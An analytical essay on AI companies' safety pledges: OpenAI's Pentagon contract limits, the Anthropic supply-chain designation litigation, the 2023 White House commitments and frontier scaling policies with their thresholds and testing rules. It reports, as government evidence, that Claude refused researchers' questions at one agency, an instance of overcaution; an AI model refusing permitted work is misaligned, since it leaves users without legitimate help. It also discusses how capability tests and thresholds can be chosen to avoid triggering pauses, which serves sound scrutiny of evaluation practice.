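The contract also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no rule requires human control, the clause forbids nothing, and the department writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. However, the extracts give a date for only one directive, not for the law, regulation and policy mentioned in this clause. Another part of the contract may settle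 this.

Besides the wording, OpenAI relies on running the models on cloud servers, keeping control of its own safeguards and involving security-cleared staff. It argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. Cloud hosting is a real obstacle to such weapons, but a weapon with a dependable data link could in principle take instructions from a distant server.

The first extracts barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". Almost any internal limit could make monitoring "constrained", and the term "private information" did not stop the department from using data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claims about surveillance "misleading at best". TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, conceded that the original language "left legitimate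 questions unanswered".

On 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department understands this to prohibit deliberate tracking, including with bought personal data. The amendment closes the largest gap, but the word "intentionally" makes a breach depend on what the user meant to do. An analyst who finds Americans' messages while searching foreign communications can say that the Americans were not the target, and outsiders could rarely prove otherwise.

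The new clause also opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which someone could read as permitting any legal surveillance. The sentence about bought data counts against that reading, because it restricts a practice that Amodei described as legal.

The table shows how three wordings apply to the same five acts, assuming each act is lawful. The middle column uses only the contract language OpenAI published, including the amendment. The last column relies on Amodei's description of Anthropic's restrictions, which did not quote the contract.

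| What the department does | "All lawful purposes" alone | OpenAI's contract extracts | Anthropic's two restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys location records on millions of Americans and has AI profile each person | Allowed | Ruled out, on the likelier reading | Ruled out |
| Tracks one American with bought data | Allowed | Ruled out, on the likelier reading | Not covered, because it is not "mass" surveillance |
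| Searches foreign messages and finds some from Americans | Allowed | Allowed, if unintended | Not covered |
| Lets AI select and attack targets alone where no rule requires human control | Allowed | Not covered | Ruled out |
| Has AI propose targets and an officer approve each one | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Neither company's wording is stricter on every point. OpenAI's amendment omits the word "mass", so it protects even a single person, whom Anthropic's restriction does not mention. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons does not depend on department policy, but it does depend on what counts as a human in the loop, and an officer who approves a target every two seconds might qualify.

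### The government's case, and where the dispute stands

The government's main argument is that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote, according to WFMD. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, adds the practical worry that if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses, the military cannot be certain that a system it depends on will work when needed.

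Some evidence supported this. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model refused during a mission. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals.

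These are good reasons for the department to choose another supplier, which Amodei acknowledged was its right, but weaker reasons for a designation that also keeps Claude out of other contractors' defence work. OpenAI also opposed the designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to such a designation.

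The courts have split because the government used two different laws. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, and its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record "slim". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The law behind that designation does not require hostile intent, and the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

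On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely. The second designation remains in force unless the court rules otherwise.

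The two sides still describe the restrictions differently. On 20 November Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, complained that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His description is much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's statement, in which Amodei also said the department was already using Claude for operational planning. Only the full contract terms could show which description is accurate. Michael said the department no longer uses Claude for "war activities". Anthropic has kept its restrictions, but they apply only to its own models, and the department can buy from companies that accept other terms.

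## 2023: the first White House commitments

In 2023, AI companies made commitments to the White House about how they build and release models. Several are firmly worded, but how much they require depends on one sentence about scope, which the White House left out of its press summaries.

### Who signed, and for how long

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the commitments on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined on 26 July 2024.

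The full July text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. Test models by red-teaming them, with both staff and outsiders.
2. Work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments.
3. Protect unreleased weights from hackers and disloyal insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help people recognise sound and images that AI has generated.
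6. Publish reports on what models can do, where they fall short and which uses suit them.
7. Prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build advanced AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The companies "intend" these promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". "Intend" is a weak verb, because a company that stopped early could say its plans had changed. The text also leaves open which country's regulations count and who decides whether they are similar enough.

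### Which models the promises covered

In the July fact sheet, which AGORA reproduces, the companies promise to test "their AI systems before their release", which suggests they will test every system. But a scope clause in the full text says that where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The companies did not hide this limit, and OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* reprints it.

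The September signatories accepted a different clause. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the promises apply to models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The clause likely changed because many of the new signatories were not competing to build the most powerful model. Under the July clause, a company with a modest model could have signed, and the promises would not have applied until it built a model more powerful than GPT-4.

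Three invented models show the difference. Suppose it is October 2023, and GPT-4 is the most powerful model on the market.

- Alder is the best model a small company has ever built, but it is weaker than GPT-4.
- Birch is more powerful than GPT-4 and than anything else its maker, a large company, has built. The company has finished training it but has not released it.
- Cedar is a smaller, cheaper model that the same company made from Birch and plans to release first. It is more powerful than GPT-4 but weaker than Birch.

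| Model | July clause | September clause |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | Not covered | Covered |
| Birch | Covered | Covered |
| Cedar | Covered | Not covered |

Cedar falls outside the September clause because the company has already "produced" a better model, Birch, even though nobody outside the company can use it. The July clause compares Cedar only with models that companies have released, so it covers Cedar while Birch is unreleased. If the company released Birch first, neither clause would cover Cedar.

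In both versions, the promises about particular models did not apply to any of the AI that people were using when the companies signed. One version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, and the other covered only models more powerful than the company's best existing one. Tim Fist, one of several researchers commenting in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), pointed out within days that the July version excluded existing models.

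The word "overall" in the clauses also leaves out a model that is mediocre at most tasks but unusually good at a dangerous one. CNAS describes how researchers repurposed an AI tool for discovering medicines to find thousands of potential chemical weapons. Fist thought the July commitments probably did not apply to such narrow systems.

The other word is "current", which could refer to the day of signing or to the day a company releases a model. Suppose Alder's maker improves it until, in 2026, it is better than GPT-4 but well behind its rivals. If the July clause fixed the frontier in July 2023, it covers the improved Alder and would eventually cover almost every new general-purpose model. If the frontier moves, the clause covers only models that are better than every model already released. The list of named models suggests a fixed date, but "industry frontier" usually means something that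 moves, and the clause doesn't include a date that would settle the question.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow scope. Fist noted that the seven July signatories included most of the organisations with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems, so a pledge about those systems could cover nearly all the relevant developers. Far more companies can build specialised tools, and he thought it would be almost impossible to get promises from all of them. This explains the omission of specialised tools better than the omission of GPT-4, because GPT-4's maker, OpenAI, was one of the seven signatories.

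The September version has a wider scope for companies behind the frontier, but it is looser in other ways. Companies promise to test and share information only in ways consistent with their "contractual obligations", and a company helps to write its own contracts. If it promised a business partner secrecy about a model's flaws, it could cite that promise to justify withholding them from other developers. The White House announced Apple's signature in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), but did not specify which version the company accepted. The version matters because a new Apple model could be the company's best while falling well short of the industry's best.

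### Testing before release

The first commitment is headed "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", but companies commit to developing a detailed red-teaming regime, which includes drawing on independent experts, only for "all major public releases of new models within scope". A release must meet all of these conditions, so the commitment does not cover internal deployment.

The July signatories also promise to give "significant attention" to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; a model's use of tools and control of physical systems; its ability to copy itself; and societal risks such as bias. The September signatories promise this only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This condition is awkward because a company often needs to test a model to learn its capabilities.

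The word "before" appears in the fact sheets and in the White House's introduction to the July text, but not in this commitment. A company would have a weak case if it cited this omission to justify releasing a model first and testing it later, because the sixth commitment mentions adversarial testing "to evaluate the model’s fitness for deployment", which makes sense only if the testing comes first.

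The commitments therefore rule out releasing a major new model within their scope with no red-teaming, or with red-teaming only by the company's own staff. The quality of the testing is left to the company, which chooses the outside testers and could hire two biologists for an afternoon or twenty for three months. Fortune's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI agree to follow AI safety rules* (2023) reported that the commitments that call for outside oversight do not specify who will audit the technology.

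### Security of model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Companies promise to treat the unreleased weights of models in scope as "core intellectual property". They also promise to limit access to people whose jobs require it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment". Unlike the testing promise, this one applies while a model is still inside the company.

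The commitment rules out letting every employee download the weights of an unreleased model like Birch. It leaves the strength of the protection to the company, because the insider-threat programme only has to be consistent with how the company protects its other valuable secrets, and a company that protects those badly can protect the weights badly too. Fist wanted companies to have some way to prove they had done enough, since security on paper can differ greatly from security that would stop a capable thief. He also noted that companies already had a financial reason to guard weights that cost tens of millions of dollars to produce.

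The commitment does not cover deliberate publication of the weights. It is meant to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release", and a company that posts the weights online has sanctioned their release. According to the fact sheet, companies also agree it is vital to release weights only when they intend to and have considered the security risks, which would still allow publication after a brief discussion. Paul Scharre of CNAS called this line "a gaping hole". Meta had released Llama 2 the week before, and an uncensored version of one variant appeared online within a day. Publication also weakens the other promises, because users can retrain a downloaded model to restore behaviour the developer had suppressed.

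### Public reporting

Companies commit to publish reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". This firm wording rules out releasing such a model and never publishing a report. Of the four promises, this is the easiest to check, because outsiders can see whether a report exists.

The commitment sets no deadline, though, so the company decides when to publish. Six months after a release, a company without a report can still say that one is coming. The commitment also uses a weaker verb for the contents of reports than for their publication, saying that they "should" include the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on societal risks, and the results of adversarial testing. A company has to disclose its evaluations of dangerous capabilities only as far as it is "responsible" to do so. That exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model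 helped design a pathogen could itself be dangerous. However, the company alone decides what to withhold, and it doesn't have to tell readers that it has withheld anything.

The testing promise applies to "major" releases and the reporting promise to "significant" ones. The commitments define neither term, so a company could argue that it had to test a release but not report on it.

### What companies "commit generally to"

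The heading of the seventh commitment covers research on societal risks, "including on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination". In the text below it, companies only "recognize the importance" of avoiding bias, but they "commit generally to" five other things: stronger trust and safety teams, more AI safety research, better privacy, the protection of children, and an effort to manage the risks of AI. The wording on bias is therefore the weakest, even though the heading names it.

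This sentence mentions no particular models, so the scope clause does not limit it. It is the vaguest and broadest of the four promises. Wang and colleagues, who later scored companies on the commitments, note that protecting children could mean blocking AI-generated abuse images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot, which are very different tasks. A company that did only one could still claim to have kept the promise.

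The word "generally" makes a breach even harder to identify. Closing every safety team and ending all safety research would surely break the promise, but few companies would want to go that far. Each company decides how to protect children and how much to spend on it.

### No result stops a release

None of the eight commitments specifies a test result that would prevent a company from releasing a model. Suppose Birch's maker runs the promised tests and outside chemists find that the model gives useful help in making a nerve agent. The company could publish a report, leave out the details because disclosing them would be irresponsible, and release Birch the next day.

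If a company red-teams a model, uses independent experts, publishes a report and then releases the model despite a bad result, it is difficult to find a clause that it has broken. In the introduction to the July text, the White House said companies have a duty to release only safe products. But the introduction comes before the list of commitments and does not define "safe", and the September document has no such introduction. The seventh commitment includes "working to proactively manage the risks of AI", but the company could answer that it had added a filter.

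The companies did not firmly promise to warn anyone either. The second commitment requires them to "work toward" sharing information and to establish or join a forum for developing shared standards. The forum "can" help members exchange news of emerging risks, but they don't have to report any particular result to it.

In 2023, developers had good reason not to set numerical limits. The commitments describe safety evaluation as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and a limit based on a poor test could have blocked harmless models while letting dangerous ones through. Even with that uncertainty, companies could have promised to tell the government about an alarming result and wait two weeks before releasing the model.

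### A temporary measure that outlasted its purpose

In its July text, the White House described the commitments as "only a first step" toward binding obligations. In September, while officials drafted an executive order, it called them "an important bridge to government action." The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) argued that the commitments offered "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. Scharre also welcomed them as a first step, provided binding regulation followed.

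This defence explains why the text had no penalties and few technical standards. It is less convincing on deadlines, because early deadlines matter more in a pledge meant to last only until new rules arrive than in a permanent one. A temporary pledge that covers only future models could expire before any signatory released a covered model.

President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. His administration evidently did not think the order replaced the commitments, since Apple was added to them nine months later. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other presidential actions listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The list did not include the companies' promises. A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required officials to review everything the government had done "pursuant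 to" Biden's order. That review does not seem to cover the companies' promises, because they are not government actions and fifteen of the sixteen companies had signed before Biden's order existed.

The commitments therefore remained formally in place, but the administration that had pledged to "remind these companies of their responsibilities" had left office. At least one signatory, Anthropic, continued to list them. They appeared on a page of voluntary commitments it updated in November 2024 (Anthropic, 2024) and in a copy it produced no earlier than June 2025.

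Since then, the law has begun to overlap with the promises. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. It covers assessing dangerous capabilities and protecting weights, two of the eight subjects of the 2023 promises. It is unclear from the 2023 text whether a state law counts as "regulations", or whether a law on two subjects ends two promises, all eight or none. The drafters could have avoided this doubt by giving each promise its own end date and requiring companies to announce when they stopped following it.

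## 2023 to 2024: promises to stop at a danger threshold

Under the 2023 White House commitments, a company could run every test it had promised, get an alarming result and release the model anyway. By May 2024 three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published promises that addressed this gap. Each company promised to add safeguards if a model reached a stated level of danger, and to stop if it could not add them in time.

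A ferry company makes the same kind of promise when it says it will not sail in winds above 50 knots. The promise does not restrict the company on a calm day, and on a rough day, whether the ferry may sail could depend on where the company has mounted its wind gauge.

### The first three frameworks

ARC Evals, now called METR, outlined the idea in a September 2023 blog post. It also helped Anthropic write its policy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

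Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme on biosafety levels, the US government's tiers of precaution for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at level 2. A level 3 model would either substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

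Anthropic's central promise reads "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company's ability to build models outstrips its ability to follow the safety procedures. "Commit to" is firm wording, and the promise covers training as well as release. It clearly rules out some acts, such as continuing to train a model that had triggered the level 3 tests while the company's security work was six months behind. A later passage specifies that Anthropic will pause training if safeguards against theft are not ready, so the "and/or" does not let it merely delay deployment in that case.

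The policy also lets Anthropic relax its restrictions in two situations. First, after a pause, Anthropic may decide that the test was "overly conservative", write new tests, amend the policy and resume training. This keeps a false alarm from halting work permanently, but the company that wants to resume training also judges whether the alarm was false. Its board must approve the amendment after consulting another governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Second, in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were racing towards a global catastrophe, Anthropic would consider "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in consultation with governments.

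In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI rates each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. Models "can be deployed" only if their "post-mitigation" score is medium or below, and the company can develop them further only if that score is high or below. The word "only" turns these permissions into bans on deploying or further developing models that score higher. OpenAI repeats the ban on release in stronger words ("we will not continue with deployment") and, elsewhere, in weaker ones ("we are aiming to keep" risk at medium or below). A company that missed the target could quote the weaker version, but the firm sentences appear under the heading "Safety baselines", where readers would expect to find the promise.

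"Post-mitigation" means after the company has added safeguards. OpenAI may therefore sell a model that could break into well-defended computers by itself, provided the company judges that its safeguards bring the score down far enough. Selling only to trusted customers may count as a safeguard. The pledge rules out releasing a dangerous model only when it lacks adequate protection.

Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2024), listed seven "Critical Capability Levels" and planned tests that would give a warning before a model reached one. If a model set off the warning before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols". "Would" is weaker than "will" because it describes what the company expects to do. The second "or" is more important because the additional protocols include writing a more precise test, which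 the company could do instead of pausing and still keep to the wording.

According to the same sentence, these steps are meant to ensure that no model at a critical level is released without "appropriate" protection. A fair reading therefore rules out releasing one with no safeguards at all. But Google DeepMind only aimed to have the framework in operation by early 2025, and until then it could have replied that the procedure had not started. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends comparing the document with the other two. The comparison supports the post's criticism, at least on the operative verb.

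### The promise made in Seoul

Four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that only three had already released detailed policies. The other thirteen were promising to respect thresholds they had not yet published, and they had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish them.

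The clauses on thresholds, as AGORA reproduces them, vary in strength:

- Companies "will" set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".
- They "should" define these with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".
- They will set out the processes "they intend to follow" if a model reaches a threshold. These include going ahead "only if they assess" that the remaining risk would stay below it.
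- In extreme cases, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards that would keep the risk under the threshold "cannot be applied".

The last of these promises passes the breach test. Suppose a company finds that its new model has crossed its published threshold for help with biological weapons. Its engineers conclude that no safeguard would work, but a rival has just released a similar model. Releasing the new model would plainly break the promise, which has no exception for competition or cost.

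The ban applies only when a company cannot apply adequate safeguards. A lawyer might argue that a safeguard that would take six months to build can still be applied, so the ban does not yet cover a company that releases Elm without waiting for it. The better reading is that the company must wait, because the preceding clause allows release only if the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and the companies also promised to adhere to all these commitments. But in the preceding clause, they promised only to set out processes they "intend" to follow.

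"Develop" also needs interpretation. A company usually discovers that a model is dangerous by testing it, and by then the model exists, so the promise must mean that the company will not develop it *further*. The pledge does not cover what should happen to the existing weights, apart from a general duty to explain how the company will keep unreleased weights secure. Anthropic's policy was more specific about the weights. If a model had already passed the next level during training, staff would immediately lock down access to them and senior managers would decide whether to delete them.

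Elm is a clear case only because its maker had made four decisions against its own commercial interests, all of which the Seoul text leaves to the company. The maker had counted biological weapons as a severe risk, set the threshold low enough for Elm to cross it, tested Elm thoroughly enough to detect this, and admitted that the safeguards would fail.

### Which risks count

The Seoul signatories promised to deal with "severe risks" but did not define them. The three frameworks that already existed show how much the missing definition matters. The table covers only the dangers for which each company set a threshold in the first version of its framework.

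| What a new model could do | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help an amateur grow a known pathogen | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Help someone make a nerve agent | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Sway a national election with persuasive messages | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Greatly speed up AI research | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

Some of these gaps were smaller in practice. Google DeepMind said it was already testing models for chemical, radiological and nuclear dangers, and might add them to the framework. Anthropic mentioned AI research in its early guesses about level 4, and promised to define that level before it first trained a level 3 model. It handled misinformation separately. But a company that tests for a danger without setting a threshold has not promised to stop, whatever the tests find.

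### Where the threshold lies

Companies can cover the same risk and still set different thresholds for stopping. For example, a model might give trained virologists meaningful help in producing a known pathogen but be of little use to anyone else. OpenAI would have rated it "medium" and could have released it. Google DeepMind's threshold for help to experts concerned *novel* threats, so this model would not have reached it. Anthropic's threshold was whether access to a model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, and this model might well have met it.

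If the wording let a company compare its model with everything already available, including rival models, the threshold would rise each time a competitor released something dangerous. Anthropic ruled this out in a footnote. It wrote that other companies' language models do not count towards the baseline, because the risk they pose does not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

OpenAI reserved "critical", the rating that would stop further development, for extreme abilities. In cybersecurity, for example, a model would be rated critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software without human help. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi was very happy that the framework existed but thought its critical thresholds seemed too high, and warned that a mistake in setting them could be fatal. The higher the threshold, the fewer models the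 promise affects, though a high threshold may still be right if a lower one would halt harmless work.

### How the model is tested

A threshold has no effect until a test shows that a model has reached it, so a company first has to choose when to test. The three companies measured progress in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. If a model's effective compute grew fivefold in two months, OpenAI would have tested it twice, once after each doubling. Anthropic would have tested it once, after a fourfold increase. Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test after each sixfold increase, so it might not have tested it.

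Anthropic tried to design each test so that a model would pass it, and so trigger a warning, with about a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests, a test should trigger the warning before a model reaches the dangerous level.

How hard the testers try matters at least as much, and even a numerical threshold can leave that unspecified. A company might publish this promise: "If a model scores 40% or more on our cyberattack test, we will not release it without further safeguards." The test has 100 tasks, each a simulated break-in. The company's new model, Fir, completes 32 tasks with one attempt at each. When testers give it five attempts at each and count a task as completed if any attempt works, it completes 55.

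The company may release Fir the next day if it scores 32%, but doing so after a score of 55% would break its promise. The promise does not specify the number of attempts, so the company could honestly report either result.

A simple model shows how the scores can differ so much. Suppose Fir always completes 22 of the tasks, never completes 29, and has a one-in-five chance on each attempt at the other 49. The chance that it fails a given one of those 49 tasks *n* times in a row is 0.8^n, so its expected score with *n* attempts per task is 22 + 49 × (1 − 0.8^n).

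| Attempts per task | Expected score | Does the promise stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% | No |
| 2 | 39.6% | No |
| 3 | 45.9% | Yes |
| 5 | 54.9% | Yes |
| 10 | 65.7% | Yes |

At two attempts, the company could change the answer just by rounding to the nearest whole number.

The right number of attempts depends on the danger. A hacker can often retry easily and see at once whether the attack worked, so five attempts, or fifty, may be realistic. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might spend weeks on a failed batch, so a single attempt is more realistic. A company that reports 32% is therefore not necessarily cheating. But if it can choose the number of attempts after seeing the results, the 40% limit restrains it very little.

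Anthropic settled this question in advance for its test of whether a model could act autonomously. The model would get ten tries at each task and pass the task if it succeeded once, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. A model that passed at least half the tasks reached the threshold. Under this rule, Fir would score about 66% and trigger the promise. However, the main text of the policy describes the threshold as a "50% aggregate success rate", which a reader who missed the appendix could take to mean half of all attempts. Fir succeeds in 32% of attempts, so under that reading it would not trigger the promise.

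Anthropic described the five tasks in its ten-try rule as placeholders, and it had no comparable figures for weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI published a sample scorecard with "X%" where the numbers would go. Google DeepMind promised to define a "pass" condition later.

Anthropic and OpenAI both addressed how much effort should go into testing a model's abilities. Anthropic counted what a model could do after extra work costing less than 1% of its training, and OpenAI undertook to test versions that it had tuned for the relevant misuse, with no safeguards in place. Neither policy would have let a company test only the public version of its model and treat refusals as proof that the model lacked the ability. The Seoul signatories promised to "assess whether these thresholds have been breached", but set no minimum effort.

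### Whether the safeguards suffice

If a model crosses the threshold, the company must decide whether its safeguards bring the risk back down. Anthropic gave the most detail. It said it would deploy a level 3 model, even internally, only after world-class experts had attacked the safeguards and failed to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. It expected the testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject, and said students or people with only general expertise would not qualify as testers. These requirements rule out a token test, but experts can disagree about what counts as significant help.

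OpenAI said that its chief executive, or someone the chief executive chose, would make the decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, but the decision-maker could act without the group, and the board could reverse the decision. OpenAI also promised that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations and safeguards. The advisory group would decide how often to hold these audits, and the company's leaders or board could ask for more. In two worked scenarios, OpenAI added the caveat "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found".

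Google DeepMind described four levels of protection for deployed models, from ordinary filters to near-certain prevention of access to dangerous capabilities, and five levels of security for model weights. It had not yet matched these levels to the dangers on its list, so a reader could not tell which protections would apply to, for example, a model that helped amateurs make biological weapons.

The Seoul text gives companies the most discretion over this decision, because a company may go ahead if it assesses that the remaining risk is below its threshold. The signatories also agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in judging risks and safeguards, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep this promise by saying so.

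The signatories are allowed to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so Elm's maker could also raise a threshold the day after Elm crossed it. Critics could point to the change, but they would struggle to find a clause that the company had broken.

### The argument over who sets the thresholds

Supporters of letting companies set their own thresholds can fairly say that nobody knew in 2023 where the thresholds should be. Anthropic compared its scheme to "building the airplane while flying it", and OpenAI called its own thresholds "speculative". "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Google DeepMind said when it announced its framework that the risks were beyond the reach of existing models. Companies could also revise a bad threshold faster than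 a regulator could. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, had reached version 3.4 by July of that year.

Companies also know their own systems best. They can test a half-trained model that no outsider has seen, and their engineers know how to get the best performance from it. Anthropic adds that it has consistently found work with frontier models essential to developing new ways of reducing the risk. These are strong reasons for company staff to help design and run the tests, but weaker reasons for letting the company decide alone what counts as a dangerous result, since it loses money whenever a result requires it to stop.

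That conflict of interest is the main argument against letting companies set their own thresholds. A company can set its threshold just above the model it plans to sell next, and an outsider may be unable to tell this from an honest judgement. thezvi wrote that OpenAI's framework depends on the company honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics. METR's comparison found that the three original frameworks shared key elements, such as a description of the threats they covered. METR helped Anthropic with its policy, so it is not disinterested, but its comparison relies on excerpts that anyone can check. The shared structure makes the differences in risks, thresholds and tests harder to justify, because the companies were trying to do the same thing.

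Others wanted outsiders to set the limits. Computer Weekly quoted a call at the time of the Seoul summit for agreement on "red lines" where AI development would become unacceptably dangerous. At the summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Because the countries had only agreed to develop these thresholds, the Seoul promise could apply only to the ones companies set themselves.

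IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compares company policy with British government guidance, tentatively proposes numerical risk thresholds. In one example, a model would reach the equivalent of Anthropic's level 3 if the risk it posed before safeguards exceeded 1 in a million, and level 4 if that risk exceeded 1 in 10,000. Such figures would make companies easier to compare and prevent a company from quietly redefining "substantial". But nobody can directly measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the company estimated it, the company would regain much of the discretion that the number was meant to remove.

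Having someone outside the company set the threshold therefore settles only one of the four decisions. If a government had fixed Fir's limit at 40%, the company could still have counted one attempt per task. Because the science is immature, a company can be excused for a threshold that turns out to be wrong, but it has little excuse for leaving out how it will measure against that threshold. Anthropic published its number of attempts in September 2023, for a test it expected to rewrite.

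## 2024 to 2026: checking conduct against the text

After working out what a pledge forbids, a reader can check what the company did, most simply by asking it. MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories a year after the first White House commitments, and six replied. In December 2024 the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, asked Amazon for a statement on its commitments. Amazon's press office later wrote that unexpected absences had delayed its answer, according to emails published by the Brennan Center (2025). Such answers are useful, but each company decides what to include, and the 2023 text does not require a reply.

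### Eight promises, 480 marks

Wang and colleagues checked the same commitments more systematically. They answered their 30 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, for each of the 16 signatories. A company earned a mark if its own published documents showed it had done what the indicator describes. The team ignored leaks, press reports, outside research and anything that appeared after 31 December 2024.

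To earn the mark for external red-teaming, for example, a company had to describe a structured exercise devoted to outside testing and say what the testers did. A standing offer to pay people who report flaws did not count.

The companies earned 256 of the 480 marks, an average of 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 marks (83%), and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 4 (13%). The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for work on AI safety.

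Two members of the team scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. If each had answered "yes" at random in 53% of cases, about the share in the final results, they would have agreed on roughly half the items, so their agreement was about midway between chance and full agreement. Wang and colleagues trace many of the 117 disagreements to ambiguous wording in the commitments, and others to large differences in how detailed the companies' documents were. All four researchers discussed each disputed item until they agreed on a score.

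They also refined their criteria as they went along. This is a sensible way to handle a vague text, but it means the evidence could influence the criteria used to judge it.

Some of the final marks are easy to dispute, and another careful team might have decided the following three differently. Scale AI earned the mark for helping with society's greatest challenges because it had partnered with a think tank on international security. Amazon did not get that mark because its services for drug development and saving energy were commercial. OpenAI did not get the mark for helping citizens understand AI, although it and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education. The team's reason was that the fund's description mentioned what AI can do but not its nature, limitations or impact.

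Each mark is worth 3.3 percentage points of a company's score, so changing one mark would bring Anthropic (24 marks) level with OpenAI. No plausible set of changes would bring Apple level with either. The scores are therefore reliable evidence of large differences between companies, but not of small ones. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every mark, so readers can change any mark they disagree with and recalculate the scores.

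Readers can also change the weights. Public reporting has seven indicators, while rewards for outsiders who find flaws have only two. If each of the eight promises counted equally, the average would fall from 53% to 49%.

### When a zero is evidence of a breach

A zero means that the team found too little public evidence to award the mark. Whether it also suggests a breach depends on what the company promised to do:

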